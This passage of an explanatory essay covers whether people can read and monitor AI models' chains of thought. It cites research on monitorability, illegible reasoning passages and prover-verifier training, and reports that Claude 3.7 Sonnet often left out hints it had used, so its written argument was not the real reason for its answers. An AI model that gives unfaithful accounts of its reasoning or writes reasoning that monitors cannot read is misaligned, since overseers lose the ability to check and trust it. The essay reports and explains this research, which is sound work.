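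Even if people can follow every machine proof so far, they might not be able to follow those of a system that worked out mathematics on its own. Today's models learned from human papers, and the Navier–Stokes proof reflects that training. Lei and Ren list earlier human work that used rapid oscillations to produce a chosen average effect in a fluid.

### Whether people can read a model's working

People may want to know how a machine arrived at a proof, as well as see the published version. Tao thinks that accounts of false starts help mathematicians understand a result. People who are unsure of a machine's aims have a stronger reason to read its working, which may reveal what it was trying to do. But the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that language models write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words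 a minute, one person would need about 740 years to read them all without a break.

Shorter pieces of a model's working are often readable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues suggest two reasons in their 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Models first learn to write by imitating human text, so their written reasoning starts out in human language. They also do only limited computing for each word, so on a hard problem they have to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person multiplying large numbers needs paper.

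Neither reason guarantees that the text will stay readable. After the first stage of training, developers reward models for reaching right answers, and a model can earn this reward whether or not people can read its chain of thought. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained in this way, mixed several languages in its chain of thought. When the company added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read but performance got slightly worse.

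Arun Jose tested 14 reasoning models for *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Many of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other AI systems could understand, and then gave readable answers. This happened more often on harder questions, as one might expect if the models' thoughts were too advanced for us. The passages also seemed to help the models answer correctly, since accuracy fell by 53 per cent when they could use only the readable parts.

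When Jose ran the same questions repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more likely to be right, which suggests that strange text isn't a sign of superior thinking. A more ordinary explanation is that training rewards everything a model wrote on the way to a right answer, including odd habits that contributed nothing.

A model's written reasoning can be readable and still mislead. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have followed an argument that was not the real reason for the answer.

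*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that training models for right answers at the scale then in use had not made their reasoning much harder to monitor. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Developers can train models to show working that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a large model solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one judge whether each solution was right. They rewarded the large model sometimes for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and sometimes for wrong solutions that did. Over time the small model got better at spotting the wrong ones. People working under time pressure also found the correct solutions easier to check, although the training had not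 used their judgements.

The researchers also trained a model only to get the right answers. People then made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking its solutions as they had before this training. The solutions were harder to follow because training had made the model worse at showing its work. They did not contain ideas beyond human understanding, since the problems were still school mathematics.

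The model trained to produce checkable solutions got fewer answers right than one trained for correctness alone. A developer might avoid this by letting one model find the answer and training a second to explain it. But the second model might give people a clear and correct argument that the first model never used, as ChatGPT did with the faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1.
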